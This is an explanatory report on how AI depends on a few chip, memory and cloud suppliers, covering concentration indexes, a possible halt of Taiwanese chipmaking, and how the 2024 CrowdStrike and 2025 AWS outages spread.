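# AI's dependence on a few chip makers and cloud providers

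## Which suppliers does AI depend on, and why are they hard to replace?

Companies train and run advanced AI models on accelerators, chips specialised for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The supply chain from raw silicon to a working AI service depends on a few firms. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes all the machines that print the finest chip patterns. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most advanced chips and does most of the assembly of processors and memory into finished accelerators. Nvidia, in California, designs most accelerators. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest hyperscale clouds, businesses that rent out computing from very large data centres around the world.

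Trouble at one of these firms can cut off the supply of new chips or take down running services. A halt in chip supply slows AI over months, because the chips already in data centres keep working, whereas users notice a service outage within minutes.

A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone stops the whole system, because nothing else can do its job in time. A spare generator that takes an hour to start, for example, is fast enough for a warehouse but not for a surgeon in the middle of an operation. A common-cause failure, also called a common-mode failure, happens when one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail. For example, a flood can disable two servers at once if they are in the same building.

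### Why a backup helps less than it seems

The usual remedy for a single point of failure is a backup. Suppose two AI services are each down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both will be down at once about 1% of 1% of the time, or 53 minutes a year.

Reliability engineers correct this sum with the beta factor, which came out of work on nuclear safety systems in the 1970s. Let p be each service's chance of being down, and β the share of its failures that come from a cause common to both services. Then

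P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp covers shared causes, which take down both services at once, so the backup doesn't help. The squared term covers the remaining failures, which take down both services only when they coincide by chance. With p = 1% and β = 0, the formula gives the same 53 minutes a year as before. If one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 10%), shared causes contribute 0.1% and coincidences 0.0081%, which together make about 9.5 hours of downtime a year, almost eleven times as much.

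About 8.8 of those 9.5 hours come from the shared causes, so adding a third service with the same exposure would save only about 42 minutes a year. Lowering β would help more, but that requires finding out what the services have in common. This is difficult because two companies can both rely on a supplier that neither of them advertises. An estimate of β for AI services has to come from real outages, such as the one on 3 September 2026.

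### From a lithography machine to a rented server

The processor in an AI accelerator such as Nvidia's Blackwell GPU is made with ASML's machines for EUV lithography, which prints very fine chip patterns with extreme-ultraviolet light. ASML's share of these machines was 100% as of July 2026, according to Akimitsu's economics paper *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Inside the machine, a laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors. Two German firms supply key parts: Zeiss makes the mirrors and Trumpf makes the laser. A rival would therefore need equivalents of ASML's suppliers as well as its own machine. It would also need the know-how, since ASML and its partners worked on the technique for some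 two decades before chipmakers began mass production with it around 2019. Nikon and Canon still sell older kinds of lithography machine but never brought an EUV machine to market.

TSMC uses these machines to make the processor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication, meaning the 3- to 5-nanometre generations of chip that current accelerators use. Samsung and Intel also own EUV machines, so access to them cannot explain TSMC's lead. Much of the explanation is yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Making an advanced chip can take a thousand steps or more. If each of a thousand steps went right 99.99% of the time, about 90% of chips would work, but at 99.9% only 37% would. Real defects don't follow such a simple rule, but the calculation shows how a small difference in process control can lead to a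 large difference in cost and output. TSMC improves its yields by making chips in enormous volume, which a smaller competitor cannot do. A customer who leaves TSMC also has to redo much of the chip's physical design, because each manufacturer's process has its own rules.

Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make essentially all of it, and SK Hynix had about 57% of the market in 2025, according to Akimitsu's figures. To build a stack, the makers thin each memory chip, pile up a dozen or so, and run tiny vertical wires through the pile. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. A new supplier would have to master this process and then convince each accelerator designer that its stacks work with that designer's chip.

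Advanced packaging joins the memory and the processor into one accelerator. In TSMC's main process, CoWoS, the parts sit side by side on a thin, densely wired layer. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of this work at about 90%. Epoch AI estimates that fabrication of the processor takes place roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before, so a stoppage in fabrication takes longer to affect deliveries.

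Packaging and memory were also the tightest parts of the chain in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply, but only about 12% of advanced processor output. Most of the other processors went into phones and other products, so TSMC could in principle shift production from phones to AI if processors ran short. Packaging had almost no other users to take capacity from. TSMC has been expanding it quickly. Industry estimates used by Epoch AI put capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. But an established supplier's growth is a poor guide to how fast a new one could start.

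Nvidia makes none of these parts but supplies the design and the software. Akimitsu puts its share of AI accelerators at 86%. Its main protection against rivals is CUDA, the programming platform it launched in 2007, for which engineers have since written a huge stock of libraries and finely tuned code. Moving to AMD's chips or Google's TPUs means rewriting some of that code, testing it and recovering the lost speed. Still, Nvidia is easier to replace than ASML or TSMC. Google and Amazon already have their own accelerators, mainly for use in their own data centres. If Nvidia went out of business, the factories that serve it would still exist, and other designers would want the capacity.

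Finished accelerators go into servers, which AI companies rent from cloud providers. AWS (Amazon Web Services), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud together hold 63% of cloud infrastructure. Switching providers is hard mostly because of the customer's own data and code. Data takes time to copy, and a provider may charge for every gigabyte that leaves. The code is often the larger problem, since programmers write it around one provider's databases, permissions, and tools for starting and monitoring machines. A company may be able to move in minutes if it has kept a working copy of its service on a second cloud, but otherwise it may need months, which is far longer than an outage lasts.

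### Measuring the concentration

Economists measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 10 × 10², or 1,000. US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Akimitsu's score for HBM is 4,174, based on shares of 57%, 22% and 21% (3,249 + 484 + 441). Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would make a market just as concentrated.

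| Step | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Chip-design software | top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| Cloud infrastructure | top three firms, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of leading AI models | top provider, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

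Akimitsu publishes no index for accelerators or advanced fabrication, but a leader with an 86% share contributes 7,396 by itself and one with 90% contributes 8,100, so both markets belong near the top. Someone choosing an AI model has about a dozen providers to pick from, and the choice narrows at almost every step back through the supply chain towards chip manufacturing.

Some of these numbers are more reliable than others. The 10,000 for EUV machines is reliable because a sole maker scores 10,000 by definition. The scores for packaging, memory and cloud come from three market-research firms, TrendForce, Counterpoint and Synergy, which Akimitsu names under the tables but leaves out of the bibliography, so readers have to use a companion website to check them. Akimitsu's claim that Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced chips cites a 2021 report, which predates TSMC's production of advanced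 chips in Arizona, so Epoch AI's estimate for TSMC is better. Akimitsu attributes Nvidia's 86% to the same 2021 report in the text, but to unnamed "analyst estimates" under the table.

The scores also depend on how each market is defined. CoWoS is TSMC's own process, and a broader definition of advanced packaging would include more of Intel's and Samsung's work. The cloud score uses revenue from all customers as a proxy for computing capacity, as Akimitsu notes. None of this changes the order of the steps. Even if TSMC had only 70% of packaging, the packaging index would be at least 4,900, more than three times the figure for cloud.

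The index's larger weakness is that it doesn't measure how soon a disruption would take effect. EUV machines have the highest score in the table, but if ASML stopped deliveries, TSMC could keep printing chips with the machines it already has for as long as it had spare parts and maintenance. The chip supply would stop growing well before it shrank. Cloud services have almost the lowest score, but a cloud failure can cut off users immediately. The index also doesn't reflect the risk that one event could disrupt several suppliers. It counts SK Hynix and Samsung as separate suppliers, although both make their HBM mainly in South Korea and together account for 79% of all HBM.

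Prices also do little to reveal these dependencies. Akimitsu shows that a rise in an input's price raises the cost of the product in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a material makes up 1% of the cost of a chip, doubling its price adds about 1%, which a buyer of accelerators would barely notice, but the chip can't be made without it. Gallium, a metal used in electronics, is the extreme case because it makes up a negligible part of a chip's cost and China produces about 99% of the world's primary supply.

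*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) looks for weak points by mapping which organisations deal with each other. The researchers collected over 13,000 public documents from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract every relationship between organisations, such as a sale or an investment. The map covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 without those that appear only rarely. Computing and hardware were the most concentrated part of the network, ahead of AI models and data. TSMC ranked as the supplier furthest upstream.

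That agrees with Akimitsu's ordering, but the two sets of scores are not comparable. Cen and colleagues' HHI for hardware is 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, equal to 540 on the scale above, which would normally suggest a very competitive market. Their figure is low because they count reported relationships and ignore the size of sales. They count a small deal with a press release the same as a contract for a million chips, and they expect that weighting by revenue would show higher concentration. ASML, which has no competitor in EUV, is missing from their main rankings, though it appears among their examples of close ties as an investor in the French AI company Mistral.

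Cen and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their data. They searched Google from San Francisco, found mostly English pages, used no paid databases, and could not see private deals. They began the search from 36 large model providers, so coverage is best near those companies and thinner towards the factories, where the most serious dependencies lie. About 80% of the relationships appear in only one document. In a manual check of 50 relationships, 45 were right in every detail, four had sources that the team could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. The researchers also conclude that concentration is rising, but one of their measures, the equivalent number of equal firms, has trended upward, which means a more even spread.

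### Anthropic's many suppliers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has spread its purchases more widely than most. It runs its models on Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), which draws on the share prospectus that the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It rents the chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 it has also agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX. Anthropic's own software assigns work to the different chips and clouds. The company says this software took "years of significant investment to build", which gives some idea of how much time and money a customer starting from nothing would need to switch.

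This variety helps protect Anthropic from a fault in one cloud, which may not affect the others, and from a flaw in one chip design, which leaves three more. But TSMC manufactures all four kinds of chip, and all of them need HBM from the same three makers. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips under TSMC's 4N and 4NP processes, Trainium2 and the sixth generation of TPU under 5 nanometres, and AMD's MI350 and the seventh TPU under 3 nanometres. For a halt at TSMC, β is 1, so the formula for two suppliers failing together reduces to P = p, and having four suppliers protects Anthropic no better than having one.

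In its IPO filing, Anthropic also explains how much its computing power depends on a handful of firms that make chips and memory, mainly in East Asia, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing puts TSMC, HBM, direct leasing at the center* (Chen, 2026). *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) adds that the filing lists conflict, blockade and economic coercion in the Taiwan Strait as risks that could severely disrupt the supply of advanced chips for years. Companies use this part of a prospectus to list anything that might later give shareholders grounds to sue, so the listing doesn't indicate how likely such a disruption is. It does confirm that Anthropic, which uses four kinds of chip, regards the dependence as common to all of them.

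Spending more does not solve the problem. Anthropic's October filing put its commitments to future computing and infrastructure at $542 billion to $567 billion, and an amended version in November raised the figure to $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). These contracts give Anthropic a claim on future chips, but the claim may not be worth much in a shortage, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell competing AI and could, according to the prospectus, "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic has begun to lease data centres more directly, through partners that provide the buildings and power, which should make it less dependent on those three companies, though the servers will still need processors from TSMC.

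## What would happen to AI if Taiwan stopped making chips?

If TSMC's factories in Taiwan stopped tomorrow, people could keep using AI much as before, on the accelerators already in data centres. But AI companies would lose the new chips they count on to train larger models and serve more customers. How much they lost would depend on how long the stoppage lasted and whether packaging and shipping stopped too.

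### Ways production could stop

An invasion could damage the factories. Bloomberg Economics (2026) expects that China would begin with missile strikes and cyberattacks, and many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industry. Even an undamaged chip factory, or fab, could lose its power supply or its engineers. A blockade would leave the fabs intact but stop chips from leaving the island and fuel and materials from arriving. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) provided nearly 48% of Taiwan's electricity in 2025 (Simorre, 2026, *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz*), and the island's LNG reserves last only 11 days (Taipei Times, 2026). The fabs would probably be among the last to lose power. A Taiwanese official told Bloomberg News, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that the government would keep their power supply stable.

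Earthquakes have stopped Taiwanese fabs several times, but never for long. In September 1999 an earthquake of about magnitude 7.6 killed some 2,400 people and cut power to the chip plants at Hsinchu for days. In April 2024 one of about magnitude 7.4 struck the east coast. TSMC had more than 70% of its machines running again within ten hours, reported no damage to its EUV machines, and put its loss at about NT$3 billion ($90 million). A weaker earthquake in January 2025 cost it more, about NT$5.3 billion, apparently because it struck nearer to the plants in Tainan. Based on this record, AI would lose days or weeks of chip output in an earthquake, but a strong one directly under Hsinchu or Tainan would test TSMC more severely than any so far. Akimitsu cites research by Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that a natural disaster that hits a supplier harms its customers most when its product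 is hard to replace, as TSMC's processors are.

The 2026 Gulf war showed how Taiwan copes when imported gas and helium run short. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz on 4 March and struck Ras Laffan, Qatar's gas-export complex, according to the Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan and South Korea Safeguard Semiconductor Supply Chains Amid US-Iranian Tensions* (2026). Qatar had supplied 34% of Taiwan's LNG in 2025, enough for about 16% of the island's electricity. Taiwan's state importer, CPC, found replacement cargoes, some originally bound for Japan and South Korea. Simorre reports that the economy ministry expected higher oil and gas prices to cost CPC about $6.5 billion by June or July. State companies absorbed most of the increase, so the fabs kept their power. This remedy depended on friendly countries giving up cargoes and on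 open sea lanes to Taiwan, which a blockade would close.

Chipmakers use helium for cooling and for finding leaks, and they have no large-scale substitute. Simorre's customs data show that 86% of Taiwan's helium imports came from Qatar in 2025. The Global Taiwan Institute describes the supply as fairly diversified, but the customs data are more direct evidence. Recycling helped, with estimates of how much helium is recovered ranging from 60–75% (Global Taiwan Institute) to as much as 80–90% (Simorre). A fab that recovers 60% of its helium needs twice as much new gas as one that recovers 80%. Helium is also hard to stockpile because the liquid steadily boils away.

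Helium prices nearly doubled in some cases, but TSMC reported no significant effect, and supplies from the United States and Canada helped Taiwan's fabs avoid shutdowns. High profit margins also gave AI chips some protection. A Bloomberg Economics analyst said that in a long shortage, chipmakers might make AI chips first and cut less profitable products. Shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Given how long accelerators take to make, TSMC must have produced many of the processors in those TPUs after the war began. South Korea's memory makers, which supply most HBM, were more exposed to the helium shortage than TSMC because they had been slower to adopt recycling. A longer crisis might therefore have delayed accelerators by causing a shortage of memory.

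### What a war or blockade would cost

Bloomberg Economics published the most detailed recent estimates in February 2026, shortly before the Gulf war. It estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year.

| First-year loss | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| US GDP | 6.6% | 3.2% |
| China's GDP | 11% | 8.9% |
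| Taiwan's GDP | 40% | 12.5% |
| Output of advanced electronics | 75% (outside China) | 60% |
| Output of other goods that use chips | 65% (outside China) | 30% |

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories cut output in proportion to the chips they lose, so a carmaker with 30% fewer chips builds 30% fewer cars. The loss would be smaller if factories had stockpiles, and larger if they needed chips that nobody else can make. If every industry that needs chips stopped completely, a war would cost the world more than 15% of GDP. Chips account for only part of the total in the war scenario, which also includes a complete halt to trade between the United States and China, disrupted shipping across East Asia and panic in financial markets.

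Both scenarios last a year so that they can be compared with other studies, but Bloomberg Economics considers a war of a few months plausible and expects a blockade to end much sooner. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2026 to 2030, which focus on the costs to China, include a minor conflict that lasts only several weeks. Duration matters particularly for AI because every extra month without chips widens the shortfall, as the calculation below shows.

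The estimates also provide little information about AI itself. Bloomberg Economics models supply chains with trade data from 2022, before most of the data-centre boom. This may help explain why its total barely changed from the $10 trillion it estimated in January 2024 (reported by Taiwan News). It assumes that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge processors. The loss would be larger for accelerators, because TSMC dominates advanced fabrication and packaging. Bloomberg Economics warns that a collapse in AI investment and share prices could push the US loss above its estimate.

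### How likely is a conflict, and do chips deter it?

US intelligence agencies said in March 2026 that China did not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 (Reuters, 2026). Their assessment, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), also said Chinese officials recognise that a landing would be "extremely challenging". A few months earlier, the Pentagon had said China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027. The statements are compatible, because a country can prepare for a war it does not plan to start, but plans can change much faster than anyone can build a fab. Bloomberg Economics considers both a war and a full blockade unlikely over the next five years, though it gives no percentages. It thinks the most likely course is rising tension that costs the world 0.2% of GDP, but it also sees the risk of conflict growing.

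Some people think Taiwan's chip industry makes war less likely. In a 2021 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Tsai Ing-wen, then president of Taiwan, called the industry a "silicon shield" (Klingler-Vidra, 2026, *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*). Tsai argued that an invasion would do so much economic damage that other countries would have to help defend the island.

Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, agree that chips deter war but dispute the reason. They argue that China would have more reason to invade if TSMC could make chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, because it could seize the fabs and run them. But TSMC needs ASML's machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, so China couldn't run the fabs on its own. They think ordinary trade deters war less well because an attacker can find other buyers and suppliers, as Russia found other buyers for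 its energy after it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, argues against the idea that Taiwan's chip industry shields it from China. China's Communist Party wanted Taiwan long before there was demand for AI chips, and Xi Jinping has tied his legacy to unification. Chinese regulators are considering barring companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories, including TSMC's. Such a ban would make little sense if China wanted Taiwan for its factories.

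Pham and Scholten give a good reason why China would gain little by capturing TSMC. But a government that wants Taiwan for other reasons could accept losing the fabs, especially if losing them hurt American AI more than its own. How well the chip industry protects Taiwan therefore depends on how much economic pain China's leaders would tolerate, and that protection will weaken as Chinese companies learn to do without TSMC. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that dependence on TSMC could also trap the United States.

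### How soon the shortage would reach AI

Based on Epoch AI's estimates of production times, chip deliveries could continue for up to 16 weeks if only fabrication stopped, or about 8 weeks if packaging stopped too but planes and ships still left Taiwan. A blockade would trap even finished chips on the island, and Bloomberg Economics expects stocks elsewhere to run out within weeks.

The size of the shortage depends on how fast the supply would otherwise have grown. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, the total stock of computing power would grow at the same rate, so over 12 months it would multiply by

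2^(12/9) ≈ 2.52

With a total halt, the stock would stay at 1 instead of reaching 2.52, which would leave it about 60% lower than it would have been (1 − 1/2.52). If 10% of the planned output survived, the stock would reach about 1.15 (1 + 0.1 × 1.52), which is 54% below 2.52. The gap is smaller for shorter halts, at about 21% after three months and 37% after six.

The calculation leaves out chips already in production. Another 8 weeks of planned deliveries would reduce the 60% gap to about 54%, and 16 weeks to about 47%. The calculation also doesn't account for chips that wear out or are retired. If a tenth of today's computing power went out of use during the year, a total halt would leave a gap of about 63%. Sales also grew faster before 2024, roughly sixfold in 2023, so recent chips make up more of the real stock than the calculation assumes. This makes little difference now, since Epoch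 AI's estimate that total capacity grew 2.6 times in a year would give a gap of 62%. If growth slows, the gap will be smaller.

Recovery would depend on the state of the fabs. If output restarted at its old level and grew at its old pace, the stock would remain a year behind schedule and the gap would stay at 60%. If the fabs could immediately return to the output planned for that date, the gap would shrink to about 24% after another year. That is optimistic, because Bloomberg Economics thinks idle fabs could need months just to resume exports after a blockade.

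If AI developers faced a 60% shortfall in computing power, they could move chips from serving customers to research, or find ways to get more from the chips they have, so progress in AI would not necessarily slow by 60%. But they would have to choose between research and serving customers, when they had expected to expand both.

### Who would lose less

Companies that already own many accelerators, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, would have an advantage over those still waiting for deliveries. Fast-growing companies would suffer more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Both would have to give up much of that growth or outbid other customers for existing machines.

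Chinese developers that use Huawei's Ascend accelerators would lose less because those chips are made in mainland China. But they would start with far less computing power than developers that use Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI roughly estimates that in the third quarter of 2024, Huawei sold chips with the computing power of about 45,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, while Nvidia's sales of the H100 and the newer H200 were equivalent to about 790,000 H100s.

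China would run short of chips too. Klingler-Vidra writes that it meets only about a third of its own demand for semiconductors, and in Bloomberg Economics' war scenario, Chinese manufacturers are 30% short of chips. Still, the US lead in AI models is probably only months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so a year-long halt could narrow it considerably.

### Factories outside Taiwan

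Four manufacturers offer some alternative to TSMC's Taiwanese fabs.

| Manufacturer | Advanced production so far | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024 | 3 nanometres in the second half of 2027, 2 nanometres by the end of the decade |
| Samsung | 3- and 2-nanometre chips in South Korea | A new plant in Texas, with a large order from Tesla |
| Intel | Mainly its own processors, on its 18A process in Arizona | A newer process, 14A, planned for about 2027 |
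| Rapidus, Japan | 2-nanometre prototypes since 2025 | Mass production, planned for 2027 |

TSMC's Arizona site is the most useful of these for AI, because its 4-nanometre process is in the same family as the one used for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But much of its output goes to other products. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that Apple says the site is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026. Expansion is slow even with plenty of money. TSMC finished the second building in 2025. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the company expected to start installing machines there late in 2026. TSMC aims for volume production in the building in the second half of 2027. It broke ground on a fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but gave no production date.

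Packaging is a more serious gap. In 2025, Blackwell processors made in Arizona still had to be packaged in Taiwan to become finished accelerators. That has probably not changed, since TSMC only began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026. In June, it also signed a ten-year agreement with Amkor, an American packaging company, to expand this work in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026). Until the new US packaging capacity is running, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up accelerators whose processors are made in Arizona.

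Samsung and Intel could in theory make a large share of the processors that AI needs, because the roughly 10% of advanced fabrication outside TSMC is close to the 12% that the largest AI chip designers used in 2025. But Samsung and Intel would have to stop making their current products, and Nvidia and the other designers would have to adapt their chips to a new process, which usually takes more than a year. The chips would also need packaging, and although Samsung and Intel have their own packaging methods, a chip designed for CoWoS cannot simply switch to another one. Rapidus has not yet mass-produced chips, so its yields are unknown.

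President Trump has predicted that the United States will have half the chipmaking business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the Arizona plants will make a meaningful difference in time, because they are short of labour and water. According to Klingler-Vidra, TSMC has flown in thousands of workers from Taiwan to train local staff, so its Arizona site still relies on Taiwan for some expertise.

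All four manufacturers also depend on ASML for EUV machines, spare parts and servicing. If Taiwan's fabs were out of action, the manufacturers would all want more machines at once, and ASML delivered only 44 in 2024. New plants elsewhere reduce the danger from a war in Taiwan, but a stoppage at ASML would still affect them.

### The case for keeping chipmaking concentrated

Some researchers see an advantage in having so few suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that governments can oversee computing power more easily than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is extremely concentrated. A large AI data centre is hard to hide, a seller can refuse to deliver a chip, and an inspector can count the chips in a building. With so few suppliers,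 a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies to track or restrict most of the world's supply.

The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, and without these machines, Chinese factories have struggled to make the most advanced chips in large numbers. China also missed its 2025 targets for domestic chipmaking, according to Klingler-Vidra, though export controls may not be the reason.

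Critics reply that a government weakens this kind of power by using it. Klingler-Vidra describes how China invested more heavily in its own chip industry after the United States began restricting sales of chipmaking equipment in 2020. Chinese chip executives now propose to raise self-sufficiency from about 33% to 80% by 2030. China has missed earlier targets, so the controls may still delay it by years, but Chinese suppliers gain customers and practice each year. Controlling chips also gives only partial control over AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Chinese models appeared to close some of the gap with American ones during 2026 despite the restrictions.

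A government that uses a supply bottleneck to restrain its rivals is also vulnerable to bottlenecks they control. China, for example, refines almost all the world's gallium. Akimitsu points out that many of the most concentrated suppliers are foreign or state-controlled, which puts them beyond the reach of any one country's competition authorities.

Making the chip supply safer does not always make oversight harder, because oversight requires few companies, and those companies can have factories in many places. TSMC would be just as easy to regulate with half its fabs in Arizona, and a war in the Taiwan Strait would then do less damage. Adding a second maker of EUV machines would be a harder choice, because it would protect chipmakers against a failure at ASML but also give countries that cannot buy from ASML another possible supplier.

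## How have single failures in software and cloud services spread so widely?

A fault in software or a cloud service can stop thousands of organisations within minutes, which a halt in chip production cannot. A fault spreads that far when many systems run the same program, depend on the same control software or are housed close together. The clearest recent examples are a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, an outage in an AWS region in Virginia in 2025, and Iranian drone strikes on AWS data centres in the Gulf in 2026. AI services run on the same kinds of system, although none of these failures began at an AI company.

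### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that companies install on their computers to detect attacks. The part on each computer, called the sensor, runs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. It can watch other programs closely from there, but an error in the kernel crashes the whole computer. Between new versions of the sensor, CrowdStrike sends out files of detection rules to protect customers against new kinds of attack as soon as possible.

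CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in one of these files. In February 2024, the company introduced a new type of rule for spotting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The definition of the rule type listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field, so the sensor never looked for a 21st value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific criterion in that field. The sensor tried to read the missing value, accessed memory past the end of the list, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) instead describes the mismatch as a sensor that expected 20 fields and an update that provided 21.

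CrowdStrike had tested the new rule type by hand, with automated tests and under heavy load, but those tests also used a wildcard in the 21st field. A final checking program compared the July rule with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed it. The checks were less independent than they looked, because none tried a specific value in the 21st field on a real sensor.

CrowdStrike released the file without first sending it to a small group of computers. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then the update had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The disruption was disproportionately large because CrowdStrike's customers include airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer, estimated that the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by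 revenue, lost $5.4 billion, excluding Microsoft. The full cost was higher because the estimate leaves out smaller firms and most of the world outside the United States.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that already had it. Windows loads the sensor early in its start-up, so many machines crashed again each time they restarted, before they could download a correction. GeekWire reported that the fix was to start each machine in safe mode, which loads only essential software, and delete the faulty file. If half of the 8.5 million machines each needed 15 minutes of someone's time, the repairs took more than a million hours of work. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% of sensors were online again. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so this was close to a full recovery.

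### AWS in Northern Virginia, October 2025

Cloud providers group their data centres into regions, such as Northern Virginia or Tokyo. Each region contains several availability zones, which have separate buildings and power supplies so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others running. But the zones share much of the region's control plane, the software that starts, configures and directs the machines that do customers' work.

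On the night of 19 October 2025, programs in Northern Virginia suddenly could not find DynamoDB, a database service that many AWS customers and AWS itself use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* region traces the problem to DNS, the internet's directory, in which programs look up a service's address. AWS constantly adds and removes machines, so it updates the directory automatically. A program called the Planner draws up lists of current addresses, known as plans. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs in a different zone, so updates can continue if a zone fails. That night two of the copies interfered with each other:

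1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and another Enactor applied the newest.
3. The delayed Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the new one.
4. The other Enactor then ran a routine clean-up of very old plans. It deleted the plan that had just come back into use, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region.

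Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which process acts first. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of a zone, but it also made the race possible. The deletion left the system unable to apply any further plans, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They found the cause within 50 minutes and restored the addresses after a little more than two and a half hours. The wider outage lasted almost another 12 hours.

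| Service | Time impaired (Pacific time) | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 pm to 2:40 am | Empty address record |
| Launching new machines | 11:48 pm to 1:50 pm | Lost contact with servers, then delayed network settings |
| Load balancers | 5:30 am to 2:09 pm | Faulty health checks on newly launched machines |

The outage lasted so long because the software that manages AWS's rented machines depended on DynamoDB. One management program keeps a lease on every physical server, a temporary record that the server is under its control, and uses DynamoDB to check each server every few minutes. When the checks failed, the leases ran out one after another. Machines that were already running kept working, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease. Sharing a database saves each team at a cloud company from running its own, but it also lets a database failure reach the software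 that would normally help with the recovery.

When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew leases across the whole region at once. There were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue, making it longer. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers eventually limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the program, and by 5:28 am every server had a lease again. By then a second queue, of network settings for new machines, had built up. Until 10:36 am, some new machines started without a working network connection.

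The delayed network settings then disrupted the load balancers, which distribute incoming traffic across many machines. Health checks tested new machines before their settings had arrived, so the results alternated between failing and healthy. This triggered failover, which automatically moves work from a failed system to a backup, and the failover took working capacity out of service. Engineers fixed the connection errors by turning off automatic failover.

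The failure also affected other regions. Many customers could not sign in to the AWS console anywhere, because their logins went through Northern Virginia. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, who used one common type of login could not run queries in any region, because the software checked user groups through Northern Virginia. The support centre moved to another region as planned, but a system there returned bad account data and locked out legitimate users for almost three hours.

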